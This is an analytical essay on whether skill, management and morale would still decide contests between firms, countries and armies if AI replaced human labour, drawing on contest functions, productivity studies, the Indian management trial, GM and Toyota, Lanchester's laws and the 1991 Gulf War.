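# Whether human capital and organisational capacity remain decisive when AI replaces labour

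## The claim and its terms

Human capital and organisational capacity are two common explanations of why firms, countries and armies with similar resources often perform very differently, and why the side with fewer resources sometimes wins. Human capital is the skills, knowledge and health that make people productive. Organisational capacity is what a group can do because of its management, routines, culture and trust, beyond the skills of its members. Because both depend on people, some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have concluded that these differences in performance would largely disappear if machines did all the work, including the managing and the fighting. In their view, outcomes would depend mainly on who had more money, machines and energy, and power would be concentrated in a few hands.

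The best-known figures on how often weaker sides win come from war. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), Ivan Arreguin-Toft counted the winners of 200 wars from 1800 to 2003 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. He measured strength by multiplying population by the size of the armed forces, and halved the stronger side's result before comparing the two because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. The weaker side won 28.5% of the wars, and its share of wins rose from 11.8% in 1800–1849 to 51.2% in 1950–1999.

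Resources, at least on this crude measure, therefore leave a good deal unexplained, but skill or organisation does not necessarily fill the gap. Arreguin-Toft puts most weight on how the two sides' strategies interact, and he reviews several rival explanations, including that the two sides have unequal interests at stake and that modern arms have spread to weaker states. The question of automation depends heavily on which explanation is right. An army of machines would have no use for well-trained infantry, but a government defending its own territory would presumably still care more about the result than one fighting far from home.

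### Terms

Two shipyards with the same cranes and number of workers can illustrate the terms. If one yard has better welders, it has more human capital. If the welders are equally good but one yard's steel arrives in the right order and its foremen report mistakes early, that yard has more organisational capacity. Morale is people's willingness to keep working or fighting despite hardship or danger. A yard whose crews stay on through a bad winter has more of it than one whose crews walk out. Scale is the quantity of resources a competitor commands, such as money, machines, energy, troops or compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI systems). A yard with twice the cranes and workers has twice the scale, whatever their quality.

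AI labour is the work that AI systems and robots do in place of people. Full automation is the limiting case, in which AI systems and robots can do every task that people now do for pay or on an officer's orders. Economists often call the technology that would make this possible artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses the term for AI that can do every task a person can do.

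A factor is decisive if it can change who wins, and merely important if it changes only the margin. For example, good management may help a small airline lose market share to a large one more slowly, which is important to its owners, but the large airline still ends up with the market. The claim about automation concerns decisiveness, while much of the evidence on skill and management concerns importance, so the two need to be treated separately.

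### The argument in five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. People and organisation now make outcomes depart from resources. A competitor with less money or fewer troops can win because its people are better, or work together better.
2. AI lets money buy skill. Whoever can pay for the compute can have the best available worker, in any number.
3. AI organisations can be copied and enlarged without the usual losses. Human organisations lose more to communication, supervision and conflicting aims as they grow (their coordination cost), and organisations of AI systems would not.
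4. Scale is then the main remaining difference between competitors, and the larger one grows faster.
5. Economic scale becomes political power, so that a few people, firms or states can impose their decisions on the rest without needing their cooperation.

Different authors contributed different parts of the argument. Rudolf Laine argued in 2024 that AI would make it far easier to turn money into talent, so people without capital would lose most of their influence. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, had already argued that a company whose AI workers all served one person's aims would avoid most coordination costs and could grow much larger than any company today. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, described firms that copy whole teams along with their working culture, though he was only 25% confident in this picture and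 doubted that a single giant firm was inevitable.

The premise about the present affects how much is at stake, because if people and organisation contribute little today, scale already decides most contests and automation would change little. The more they contribute now, the more could be lost. The other premises can fail separately. If anyone can buy skilled AI workers but large organisations of them still waste effort, as large human ones do, small competitors would keep a chance. If size brings no waste but competitors differ in something money cannot readily buy, such as private data, a defensible coastline or a better AI model that its owner refuses to sell, scale would be one difference among several. And if large and small competitors grow at the same rate, the result is a lasting inequality, which is less alarming than one side pulling away from all the others.

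### The contest function

Economists have a standard formula for situations in which rivals spend resources to win something from each other. They call it a contest function. Gordon Tullock proposed the most widely used version for rent-seeking, the pursuit of gains such as government favours, and Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applied the same reasoning to battles, strikes, lawsuits and election campaigns. A survey by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, *Contest Functions* (2012), adds advertising, patent races and sport. For two competitors, A and B, it reads:

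A's share = (qA × RA)^m / [(qA × RA)^m + (qB × RB)^m]

R is the quantity of resources each side commits, and q is how well it uses them. The exponent m determines how much an advantage counts. The share can be a portion of a divisible prize, such as a market, or the probability of winning an indivisible one, such as a war. Hirshleifer left q out of his equations for simplicity but noted that one could multiply each side's resources by an effectiveness coefficient. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, use similar weights when one side has an advantage even at equal strength, such as a defender behind fortifications.

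Suppose A has resources of 1, B has resources of 2, and m is 1. If A uses its resources three times as well as B, A's term in the sum is 3 and B's is 2, so A gets 60%. At equal quality, A gets 33%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of m and for a smaller advantage in quality.

| m | A three times as good as B | A one and a half times as good | Equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 46% | 41% |
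| 1 | 60% | 43% | 33% |
| 2 | 69% | 36% | 20% |
| 3 | 77% | 30% | 11% |

In the middle column, quality is important but not decisive. With m at 2, being one and a half times as good raises A's chance of winning from 20% to 36%, but B remains the favourite. In this formula, whatever the value of m, A comes out ahead only when its advantage in quality is greater than B's advantage in resources. The value of m determines how much being ahead matters. As Jia and Skaperdas explain, the contest becomes a lottery as m approaches zero, and the stronger side wins with certainty as m grows without limit. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, calls the exponent the "decisiveness parameter", which can be confusing here because a high m makes any lead count for more, whether it comes from quality or from scale.

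In these terms, cheap and copyable AI labour would bring the two values of q together. A would drop from the first column of the table to the last, falling from 60% to 33% when m is 1 and more steeply, from 69% to 20%, when m is 2. Coordination cost can be represented as a q that falls when R rises. If B loses a quarter of its quality because of its greater size, its effective strength is 1.5 instead of 2, and with m at 1 an otherwise equal A gets 40% instead of 33%. A would lose that protection if B were an AI organisation that grew without such losses.

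The formula is an accounting device and cannot settle whether any of this will happen. Nobody observes q directly, and in practice it includes everything that the count of resources leaves out, such as terrain, luck and how much each side wants to win. Replacing workers with machines would not make all of these factors equal between the sides.

The shape of the formula is also open to question. Hirshleifer himself argued in 1989 for an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' resources instead of their ratio. He thought the ratio form suited an open battlefield with full information, and the difference form suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and exhausted victors, where the loser usually keeps something. The choice matters when competitors grow. Suppose two sides have equal quality and resources of 1 and 2. Under the difference form, with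 its scaling constant set to 1, the smaller side has a 27% chance of success. If both sides quadruple their resources, to 4 and 8, its chance falls below 2%, whereas the ratio form (with m at 1) still gives it 33%. The larger side can therefore improve its odds under the difference form by growing at the same rate as its rival, but under the ratio form it must grow faster. There is little evidence for choosing between the two forms. Jia and Skaperdas found few empirical studies of real conflicts, though they cite one in which the ratio form fitted European wars of the seventeenth century.

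### Partial and full automation

The argument in five premises is about full automation. Partial automation, in which machines do some tasks and people do the rest, may instead make human skill more valuable. Alex Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that a worker who hands some tasks to a machine may use the time to come up with better ideas, and so become more valuable to the firm. If the machine can do all of the tasks, the firm no longer needs the worker.

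Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, develop the favourable half of this. They start from a model by Michael Kremer in which production needs several essential tasks and poor work on one lowers the value of all the others. Suppose a job has three such tasks, each with a quality between 0 and 1, and the value of the output is the product of the three. With every task at 0.8, a worker who raises one of them to 0.9 adds 0.064. Once machines do the other two perfectly, the same improvement adds 0.1, over 50% more. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation. People also do the remaining tasks better because they have more time for them. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and so gives more care to strategy. But once a machine can do the last task equally well, the better worker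 in the three-task example adds nothing. Gans calls the effect on wages "less predictable" at the stage before that, when full automation is merely credible, because the worker may be contributing more just as the firm acquires an alternative.

Higher pay for the remaining human work does not mean that human skill decides more contests. If two rivals use the same machines for two of three tasks, they no longer differ in those two. A small firm that was better at the third task is now in a stronger position, while one that was better only at the other two has lost its advantage.

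*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives the clearest model of the limiting case. It assumes that compute can in principle replicate all work and that the supply of compute grows without limit. It separates bottleneck work, which growth cannot do without (such as energy, logistics and national security), from accessory work, such as crafts and fine dining. In the long run machines do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the accessory work. Before that point human effort and compute multiply each other, so more skilled people make the whole economy more productive. Afterwards they add together, and a person contributes about as much as the compute that would replace them. If 1 unit of compute could replace a country's entire workforce and the country has 100 units, doubling every worker's skill raises output by about 1%. People still have jobs and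 wages, but labour's share of income tends to zero. This result supports the view that human capital would stop being decisive, but Restrepo models a single economy with no rivals, which leaves open whether organisational capacity would too.

He also points out that people will not always pay for machines to do the work that machines could do. This is the main reason to doubt that full automation would follow quickly once it became possible. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) goes further and argues that partial automation is often cheapest in the long run, because the last few points of accuracy cost disproportionately more than the earlier ones. That balance shifts whenever accuracy gets cheaper. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly calls the premium on work that resists automation "precarious", because a breakthrough in measuring a task's results can bring its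 pay down to the cost of compute.

In late 2026 automation is still partial. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. In METR's original results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The new tests include far longer tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

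No country has a fully automated economy or army. A few companies are trying the idea on a small scale. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an AI system that runs three businesses its developer bought for the purpose. Monthly revenue at one has grown by 127.7%, while at another it is still 3% below its level at the time of purchase.

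## How much skill and management matter between firms and between countries

Economists usually estimate the contribution of organisation by subtraction. They measure what a firm or country produces, take away what its machines and workers would lead one to expect, and study what is left. The standard formula is:

Y = A × K^a × (h × L)^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is the number of workers and h is human capital per worker. The exponent a is the weight of capital in production, which economists often set at about one third. A is total factor productivity, the output that measured inputs of labour and capital do not account for. It includes organisational capacity and all other unmeasured influences on output. Doubling both K and L doubles output, so these two represent scale, while h and A correspond to q in the contest function.

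Suppose two countries have the same number of workers, but the richer one produces eight times as much. It has eight times as many machines, and its workers are twice as skilled. With a at one third, the machines explain a factor of 2 (the cube root of 8) and skill explains a factor of 1.59 (2 to the power of two thirds). Together they explain a factor of 3.17, so A must be 2.52 times as high in the richer country to account for the full factor of 8. Now suppose someone measures skill again and finds that the richer country's workers are four times as skilled. Skill then explains a factor of 2.52 and A only 1.59, although output, machines and the number of workers haven't changed. Underestimating the skill gap therefore means overestimating the gap in A, and vice versa.

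### Plants in the same industry

Even plants that make much the same product differ widely in productivity (A). Syverson (2010) reports in *What Determines Productivity?* that in the average American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th percentile. Syverson calculated that ratio from the 1977 Census of Manufactures. Fox and Smeets found a larger average ratio, 3.27, across eight Danish manufacturing and service industries, and Syverson cites estimates above 5 for China and India. Plant surveys often record hours worked but not skill, so these gaps can include differences in human capital as well as in organisation.

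The 90th and 10th percentiles compare a very good plant with a very bad one. If productivity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, two plants picked at random from the average American industry would typically differ by a factor of only about 1.3. Under the contest function, that lead could decide many contests between firms of similar size, but it would seldom let a small firm beat a very large one.

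Productivity can also lead to scale over time, because more productive plants are more likely to survive. How much this matters depends on how long a lead lasts. Syverson reports estimates that a plant 10% ahead in one year is still about 6% to 8% ahead in the next. At that rate, a lead would halve in roughly one to three years. The true decline is probably slower, because some leads are only errors in one year's figures and disappear the next year.

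Productivity can differ widely even within a single company. Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *What Do Managers Do?*, describe a study of 41 units in one company's commercial food division. The units, all in the United States, used essentially the same technology to make nearly identical products for very similar customers. The best unit was three times as productive as the worst, and still twice as productive after the researchers allowed for local labour markets, unionisation, the age of equipment, product quality and local monopoly power. Access to money can hardly explain this, since all the units had the same owner.

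However, exceptional firms may account for much of the variation. In a study of profitability that Gibbons and Henderson also cite, removing the two best and two worst performers from each industry reduced the estimated importance of the individual firm by 35% to 54%.

### The Indian management trial

None of these comparisons proves that management causes the gaps, since well-managed plants may have other advantages. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on causation, from a randomised trial in 28 Indian textile plants belonging to 17 firms. The plants wove cotton fabric in two towns in Maharashtra. The firms were family-owned, with about 270 employees on average, and their management was typical of Indian manufacturing.

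Bloom and colleagues offered 66 firms free consulting, and 17 agreed to commit their senior managers' time. The researchers then randomly assigned plants to a treatment or a control group. In both groups, consultants from a large international firm spent a month diagnosing problems. The treatment plants also received four months of intensive help in carrying out the recommendations. The consultants focused on 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as maintaining machines regularly, recording why they break down and keeping the factory floor tidy.

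Productivity in the treatment plants rose by 17% in the first year. The Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of business trials, reports that quality defects also fell by about a third and inventory by about a sixth, while output rose by 9.4% and annual profit by about $325,000. Within three years, better management had also led the treated firms to open more plants. The consulting would have cost a firm about $250,000 at commercial rates, so it would have paid for itself in under a year.

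J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* attributes the owners' failure to make these changes earlier mostly to a lack of information, though it calls the evidence speculative. Owners had often never heard of the less common practices, such as daily factory meetings. They knew about simpler ones, such as counting defects, but apparently did not believe these would raise profits. Many said their quality was already as good as other local firms'. Competition did not force them to change either, because it was hard for new firms to enter the industry and for good ones to expand.

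A gain of 17% is large for five months of advice but small compared with the differences between plants. Closing a fivefold gap like the one between strong and weak Indian plants would take about ten such gains, compounded. The trial covered only basic practices, so it doesn't set an upper limit on the effect of management as a whole. It does suggest that basic practices alone would seldom let a firm beat a much larger one.

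Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the mills nine years later and found that the original treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still well ahead of the control plants (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). Two of the most common reasons for dropping practices were that managers had left and that directors lacked time. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread between firms. Owners could therefore buy organisational capacity and copy it within their firms, but part of it depended on particular people staying in their jobs.

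### Wages before and after migration

Differences between countries are far larger than those between plants, and they cannot be studied with a trial. The closest substitute is to compare migrants' wages before and after they move. A nurse who moves from Manila to Chicago keeps her skills but leaves behind the Philippines' hospitals, equipment and laws. If her wage rises by as much as the gap in output per worker between the two countries, the Philippines' disadvantages other than skill explain the whole gap. If her wage does not change, the gap must come from skill.

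Hendricks and Schoellman (2018), in *Human Capital and Development Accounting*, applied this reasoning to immigrants to the United States. Their main source was a survey of people who became lawful permanent residents in 2003. The survey had usable wage data from before and after the move for 2,006 of them. Hendricks and Schoellman adjusted the wages for the cost of living and compared them with gross domestic product (GDP) per worker. The table gives their results for immigrants from the poorer countries.

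| Home country's GDP per worker, relative to the US | Gap in GDP per worker | Rise in wage at migration | Share of gap due to human capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/16 | 31.8 times | 3.2 times | 66% |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 11.9 times | 2.8 times | 58% |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 5.6 times | 1.9 times | 63% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the causes multiply each other. In the first row, moving to the United States multiplies a worker's wage by 3.2, which leaves a factor of about 10 of the 31.8-fold gap for human capital. Taken literally, one American worker has as much human capital as ten workers in the poorest group of countries. An advantage that large could be decisive even against a much larger workforce, but the typical gap between two plants could not.

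Hendricks and Schoellman put human capital's share at 62% for the three groups together. This estimate assumes that skilled and unskilled workers can replace each other, which is doubtful. Immigrants who had never attended high school gained 82% more from moving than college graduates did, probably because unskilled labour is scarcer in the United States than in their home countries. Allowing for this gives a range of one half to two thirds, with 60% as the best single estimate. The other 40% covers everything the migrant leaves behind, including machines, infrastructure and how well employers organise work.

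Other estimates of the human capital share run from one fifth to four fifths. One reason they differ is that immigrants are not typical of the people they leave behind. Earlier studies lacked wages from before the move, so they compared immigrants from poor and rich countries after both had arrived. Immigrants from poor countries are much more selected for education and earnings than those from rich countries, so treating them as typical made their countries' workforces look more skilled than they were. Schoellman and Hendricks had found in an earlier paper, using immigrants' earnings in 11 host countries, that the quality of labour explained only 12% of the variation in output per worker.

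Skills also do not always transfer. Most of the immigrants changed occupation, usually to a lower-paid one, as when an engineer drives a taxi. Their new wages understate what their skills could have earned, and the method wrongly counts the shortfall as a lack of human capital. Correcting for this lowers the estimate to about one half. The estimate also depends on the sample. Using separate surveys from Latin America, Hendricks and Schoellman estimated 80% for the poorer countries and 38% once they included Mexico, many of whose migrants had little schooling.

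Part of the disagreement comes only from how capital is measured. Hendricks and Schoellman measure it relative to output instead of per worker, on the view that a more productive country will accumulate more machines and that productivity and skill should get the credit for them. In the example at the start of this section, both countries have the same amount of machinery per unit of output, so this method would attribute none of the eightfold gap to capital and would raise skill's share from 22% to 33%.

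Human capital may account for about one half to two thirds of the income gap between poor countries and the United States. This estimate seems the most credible because it compares the same workers' pay before and after they migrate, though it still assumes that employers in both countries pay workers roughly what they contribute.

### General Motors and Toyota

The Indian mill owners had often not heard of better methods. General Motors (GM) knew about Toyota's methods and had far more money than its rivals, but it took more than two decades to adopt them consistently. Helper and Henderson (2014) examine why in *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors*. GM's share of the American market fell from 46% in 1980 to 20% in 2009, the year it went bankrupt.

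In 1986, GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, needed 31 hours for a standard set of assembly tasks that took 16 hours at Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan. Framingham had 130 assembly defects per hundred cars, against 45 at Takaoka. GM kept two weeks' worth of parts in stock and Toyota kept two hours' worth.

In 1984 GM and Toyota formed a joint venture called NUMMI (New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc.), which took over a GM plant in Fremont, California, that had closed two years before. Fremont had been one of GM's least productive plants, with unexcused absence often above 20% and a backlog of over 1,000 grievances. Toyota agreed to rehire the entire union hierarchy, and 99% of the assembly workers at the start of production were former Fremont employees. The plant went on to match the productivity and quality of Toyota's plants in Japan, so it is unlikely that GM lagged Toyota because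 its workers were less skilled or its unions harder to deal with.

At NUMMI, organisational capacity changed while human capital stayed nearly fixed, but this was not a controlled experiment. People who had already lost their jobs once may have been more willing to cooperate, and Toyota brought more than its way of managing people. Still, these factors seem unlikely to explain all of the change.

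GM also tried to solve its problems with money. From 1980 to 1985 it spent over $45 billion on acquisitions and automation, more than Toyota and Honda were then worth together. One senior executive ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make a GM plant look the same. A consultant to GM later recalled that the manager knew at once this was hopeless, because "we can't copy employee motivation."

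Gibbons and Henderson describe four reasons why good practices spread slowly. Managers may not know that they are behind, may not know what to do about it, may have no incentive to act, or may try hard and still fail to get the organisation to change. GM's managers spent much of the 1970s and 1980s denying that Toyota was better. Once they accepted it, they attributed Toyota's advantage to tools and stock control. Their later difficulties were mainly in getting the organisation to change.

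Much of the problem lay in what economists call relational contracts, which are understandings that no court could enforce but that people keep because they value the future relationship. Toyota's "andon" cord depended on one. A worker who noticed a fault pulled the cord to call for help, and could pull it again to stop the whole line. For a popular model, a stopped line could cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit. Managers had to trust workers to pull the cord only for good reason, and workers had to trust managers not to punish them for it. A written contract could not list every case, since an assembly plant might have over 500 work stations, each with its own tasks.

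Gibbons and Henderson distinguish two obstacles to building such an understanding. One is credibility, or whether each side believes the other's promises. Workers and managers at GM had a long history of hostility, so they had little trust in each other's promises. The other is clarity, or whether each side understands what the other is promising. Toyota's request to "continuously improve the production process" means little to someone who has never seen it done.

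Organisation appears to have outweighed scale in GM's decline. High pension and health costs for retired workers also hurt the company, but Helper and Henderson point out that these costs were high per car largely because GM was selling fewer cars. If GM had kept its 1980 market share until 2009, its labour costs per car would have been half as high.

### What the residual may hide

Case studies of this kind matter because A, the productivity statistic, is a residual, which Syverson calls "a measure of our ignorance". A sceptic can reasonably object that what looks like good organisation in the statistics is something else.

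Market power may explain some of the measured differences in productivity. Surveys usually record a plant's revenue rather than the quantity it makes, so a plant that can charge more appears more productive. At NUMMI, cars with a Toyota badge sold for over 20% more than nearly identical cars with a GM badge. Measured by revenue, the Toyota-badged cars would seem to come from a better plant, although the same people made both on the same line. Brands, software and other assets missing from the accounts can also make a plant appear more productive, as can better workers or newer machines. Estimates also vary with the method used. *Macro and Micro Dynamics of Productivity* (Foster, Grim and colleagues, 2015) tested several common methods on American plants and found that they gave noticeably different weights to the inputs, especially capital, and so different results for productivity.

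The objection about prices is weaker than it looks. In the few industries where researchers can count physical output, plants differ even more in efficiency when it is measured by that output instead of by revenue. Efficient plants tend to charge less, so revenue figures usually understate these differences. The objection about unmeasured capital is harder to dismiss with survey data alone.

The Indian trial rules out most other explanations for one industry. Because the researchers assigned plants at random, the treatment plants had no systematic advantage in market power, machinery or location, and any constant error in measuring inputs would affect both groups alike. Some results, such as the fall in defects, do not depend on the formula for A. With only 17 firms, chance could still have produced a difference between the groups. To address this, Bloom and colleagues checked how often randomly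 relabelling the plants would give an equally large effect, and collected about 100 weeks of data on each plant.

The trial does not measure how much of the total gap between plants comes from management, and the 17 firms that volunteered may have been unusually open to change. The sceptic is also right, in one sense, about unmeasured capital. Good management in the mills was an asset that cost money to install, produced a return and partly wore out over nine years. That makes it look more like something money can buy, though its effects were still real.

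### AI in American factories

Recent studies test whether organisation still matters when manufacturers adopt AI. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to collect data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. They found that AI reduced productivity and profitability in the short run but that performance rose later, a pattern known as a J-curve. Adopters also accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and shed workers.

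A dip of this kind could also come from mismeasurement in the residual. The statistics don't count the time and money firms spend on reorganising as investment, so their productivity appears to fall. But McElheran said in MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* that "AI isn't plug-and-play," and in a later version of the paper she and her colleagues argue that mismeasurement is only part of the explanation, because they could observe the disruption directly in the stocks of unfinished goods.

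McElheran and colleagues found that older firms had the largest losses, especially if they abandoned structured management practices during the transition, while younger, growth-focused firms adapted better. Early adopters later grew faster on average, but only if they got through the initial losses. Firms that survive a difficult change are probably better run than those that do not, so their growth overstates what an average firm could expect from adopting AI.

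Management also helps to predict which plants use AI at all. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a mandatory survey of about 28,500 establishments, of which 22.8% reported any use of AI in 2021. Larger plants and those with structured management of production were more likely to use it. Previously more productive plants were not, and McElheran and colleagues conclude that a lack of organisational readiness is a key barrier. This is partly an inference, since the plants themselves most often cited cost and the lack of a suitable use as barriers, followed by a lack of expertise.

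The Indian trial offers some experimental support for a link between management and technology use. Plants in the treatment group began to use computers much more, because a quality control system requires someone to record each defect and analyse the results by shift, loom and design. Software for analysing defects is of little use to a mill that does not record them, and the same is presumably true of AI.

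All of this evidence concerns partial automation. The American data end in 2021, before language models were widely used, and people still managed the plants and reorganised the work around the new systems. A firm's existing management would matter less if AI systems could plan and carry out the reorganisation themselves, which the systems in these factories could not do.

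## How much skill, morale and organisation matter in war

Unlike competing firms, armies destroy each other's resources, so a small early advantage in a battle can grow as the fighting continues. In the simplest mathematical model of this process, numbers matter more than quality. Skill and organisation matter much more in real battles than in the model, though a skilful army can win most of its battles and still lose the war.

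### Lanchester's square law

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, and M. Osipov, a Russian, independently worked out the model during the First World War. Let A and B be the number of units on each side, such as soldiers, tanks or ships. Let a and b be the rates at which one unit of each side destroys enemy units. If every unit can fire at the enemy throughout the battle, each side loses units in proportion to the number of its opponents:

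dA/dt = −b × B

dB/dt = −a × A

Dividing the first equation by the second gives a × A × dA = b × B × dB, and integrating both sides gives:

a × A² − b × B² = constant

A side's fighting strength is therefore the quality of its units times the square of their number. If 100 units fight 80 of equal quality until one side has none left, the larger force ends with 60 units, the square root of 100² − 80². It loses 40 units and destroys 80. The number is squared because each extra unit adds to the fire on the enemy and gives the enemy another target.

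A force half the size of its opponent needs four times the unit quality to draw, because strength depends on the square of numbers. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) points out that at exactly four times the quality the two armies destroy each other completely, so the smaller one needs slightly more to win. Quality includes both hitting and surviving, so a tank that hits twice as often and is half as easy to hit has four times the quality. Needing four times the quality is still a higher requirement than under the contest function, where twice is enough.

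Lanchester also had a linear law, which applies when soldiers fight one against one with hand weapons or when gunners fire into an area without seeing their targets. Extra numbers help less in these battles because strength is quality times numbers. 100 units beat 80 of equal quality with only 20 left, and a force half the size of its enemy needs only twice the quality to match it. Under the square law, a modest increase in numbers can make up for poor fighting skill, but *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) notes that this is not true under the linear law.

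The square law assumes that every unit can see and reach the enemy and switches to a new target as soon as it destroys the old one. It also assumes that nobody can take cover, retreat, surrender or bring up reinforcements. Real battles violate these assumptions. Analysts have fitted Lanchester's equations to the battles of Iwo Jima, Kursk and the Ardennes, and more recently to the war in Ukraine, but *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) describes the match between simulations and the historical record as unsatisfactory.

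In real land battles, attackers' casualties rise with their numerical advantage, by about 61% when the advantage doubles, according to *Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel of the Mana Cellular Automaton Combat Model*. The square law predicts the opposite, that doubling the 100 attackers in the example would reduce their losses against the same 80 defenders from 40 to 17. One possible reason for the historical pattern is that commanders send their largest forces against the strongest positions.

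The square law also makes some effects of organisation look like effects of numbers. Suppose the force of 80 catches the force of 100 split into two groups of 50 and fights them one at a time. It has 62 units left after beating the first group and 37 after beating the second, so the smaller side wins even though its units are no better. Catching a divided enemy takes scouting, communication and timing, and so does keeping one's own force together.

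### Force employment and the 1991 Gulf War

Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, calls the way an army uses its troops and weapons "force employment". In *Military Power* (2004), he argued that modern firepower makes it suicidal to move large groups of soldiers in the open, and that armies survive it by mastering a demanding set of methods he calls the modern system. *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (Beckley, 2010) lists its elements. Small units use cover and concealment, spread out, and move independently while others suppress the enemy with fire. They also use combined arms, in which infantry, tanks and artillery make up for each other's weaknesses. Commanders hold forces in reserve, defend in depth and concentrate troops only at chosen points. An army that does all this well partly escapes the square law, because the enemy cannot fire at units it cannot see.

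In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) had earlier used force employment to explain the one-sided Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. The coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, fewer than one in 3,000. That was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. The best published forecast had overestimated the losses threefold, and most forecasts were off by a factor of more than ten.

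Biddle disputed the usual explanation, which credited technology. It held that precision bombing destroyed the Iraqis' equipment or their will to fight, and that tanks with thermal sights, which detect heat through darkness and dust, destroyed the rest from a safe distance. Biddle objected that about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing. At least 600 of them belonged to units that fought back, more than the entire German army had in Normandy in July 1944. The US Marines mostly used 1960s tanks without thermal sights, yet lost fewer tanks than the US Army did. Biddle also thought the low quality of Iraqi troops was not a sufficient explanation, because armies that seemed no better had inflicted far heavier losses in earlier wars.

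Biddle's explanation is that new technology made mistakes much more damaging. His main evidence is a battle in a sandstorm on 26 February, near a map line called 73 Easting. An American cavalry regiment attacked a larger force from the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite troops, and destroyed 113 armoured vehicles while losing one vehicle to Iraqi fire.

The Iraqis had made two serious errors. They had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The piles were visible from thousands of metres away, and American shells went straight through them. Iraqi observation posts also failed to warn the main force. Weeks of bombing had taught crews to stay out of their vehicles, so many tanks were probably empty or only partly manned when the attack began.

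The US Army and two research organisations had built a detailed computer reconstruction of the battle. This let Biddle rerun the battle with one or more factors changed.

| Iraqi errors | American side | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Both | As in the real battle | 2 |
| No warning only | As in the real battle | 5 |
| Poor positions only | As in the real battle | About 2 |
| Neither | As in the real battle | Almost 50 |
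| Both | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor positions only | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Both | No thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |
| Both | Attackers strung out instead of concentrated | More than 25 |

With both errors corrected, the Americans lose over 70% of their vehicles and Iraqi losses fall from 86 to about 30. Thermal sights cannot detect a tank hidden below ground level until the Americans are close, and by then the Iraqis can see them too. Correcting only one error makes almost no difference, because the American weapons can exploit either one. If the Americans have no thermal sights, correcting one error makes a large difference.

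Biddle concluded from these results that technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changes little between equally skilled ones. Gans and Goldfarb describe a similar pattern in partial automation, where better machines make the remaining human work more valuable.

The table also supports part of the case for technology. Without thermal sights and control of the air, the Americans would have lost 40 vehicles even though the Iraqis made both errors. Beckley emphasises the quality of the tanks themselves. American shells could penetrate Iraqi tanks from 3,700 metres, while Iraqi shells fired from within 500 metres often failed to damage American ones. Biddle's view that skill and technology multiplied each other fits the evidence better than either explanation alone, but it rests heavily on simulations of a single battle, which he acknowledges cannot match the realism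 of observing actual events.

Skill may well have decided the Battle of 73 Easting, but probably not the war. The coalition outnumbered the Iraqis across the theatre and could bomb them at will, so it would very likely have beaten a more competent Iraqi army too, though with much heavier losses.

### Morale, coups and unequal treatment

Skill is of little use if soldiers will not fight. In a well-known 1948 study, Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz argued that German units held together for so long in the Second World War mainly because soldiers were loyal to the few comrades they lived and fought with, and much less because of Nazi ideology. Omer Bartov and others have since given ideology a larger role. In *ISSF Roundtable XII-11*, a discussion among scholars of war, Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2021) describe this disagreement as the main division in research on why soldiers fight. The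 answer affects how far an army can create morale, because it can build loyalty by keeping the same people together but has less control over whether they believe in the cause.

Some rulers deliberately make their armies less effective because they fear a military coup. Caitlin Talmadge examines such regimes in *The Dictator's Army* (2015). Common precautions include purging officers, basing promotion on loyalty instead of ability, restricting communication and encouraging rivalry between the services. These measures work because plotters, like commanders in battle, need officers who trust each other and units that can act together. Talmadge judges an army by whether it can carry out basic tactics and complex operations, regardless of whether it wins. This is a sensible way to study organisation, since an army can fight well and still lose to a much larger one.

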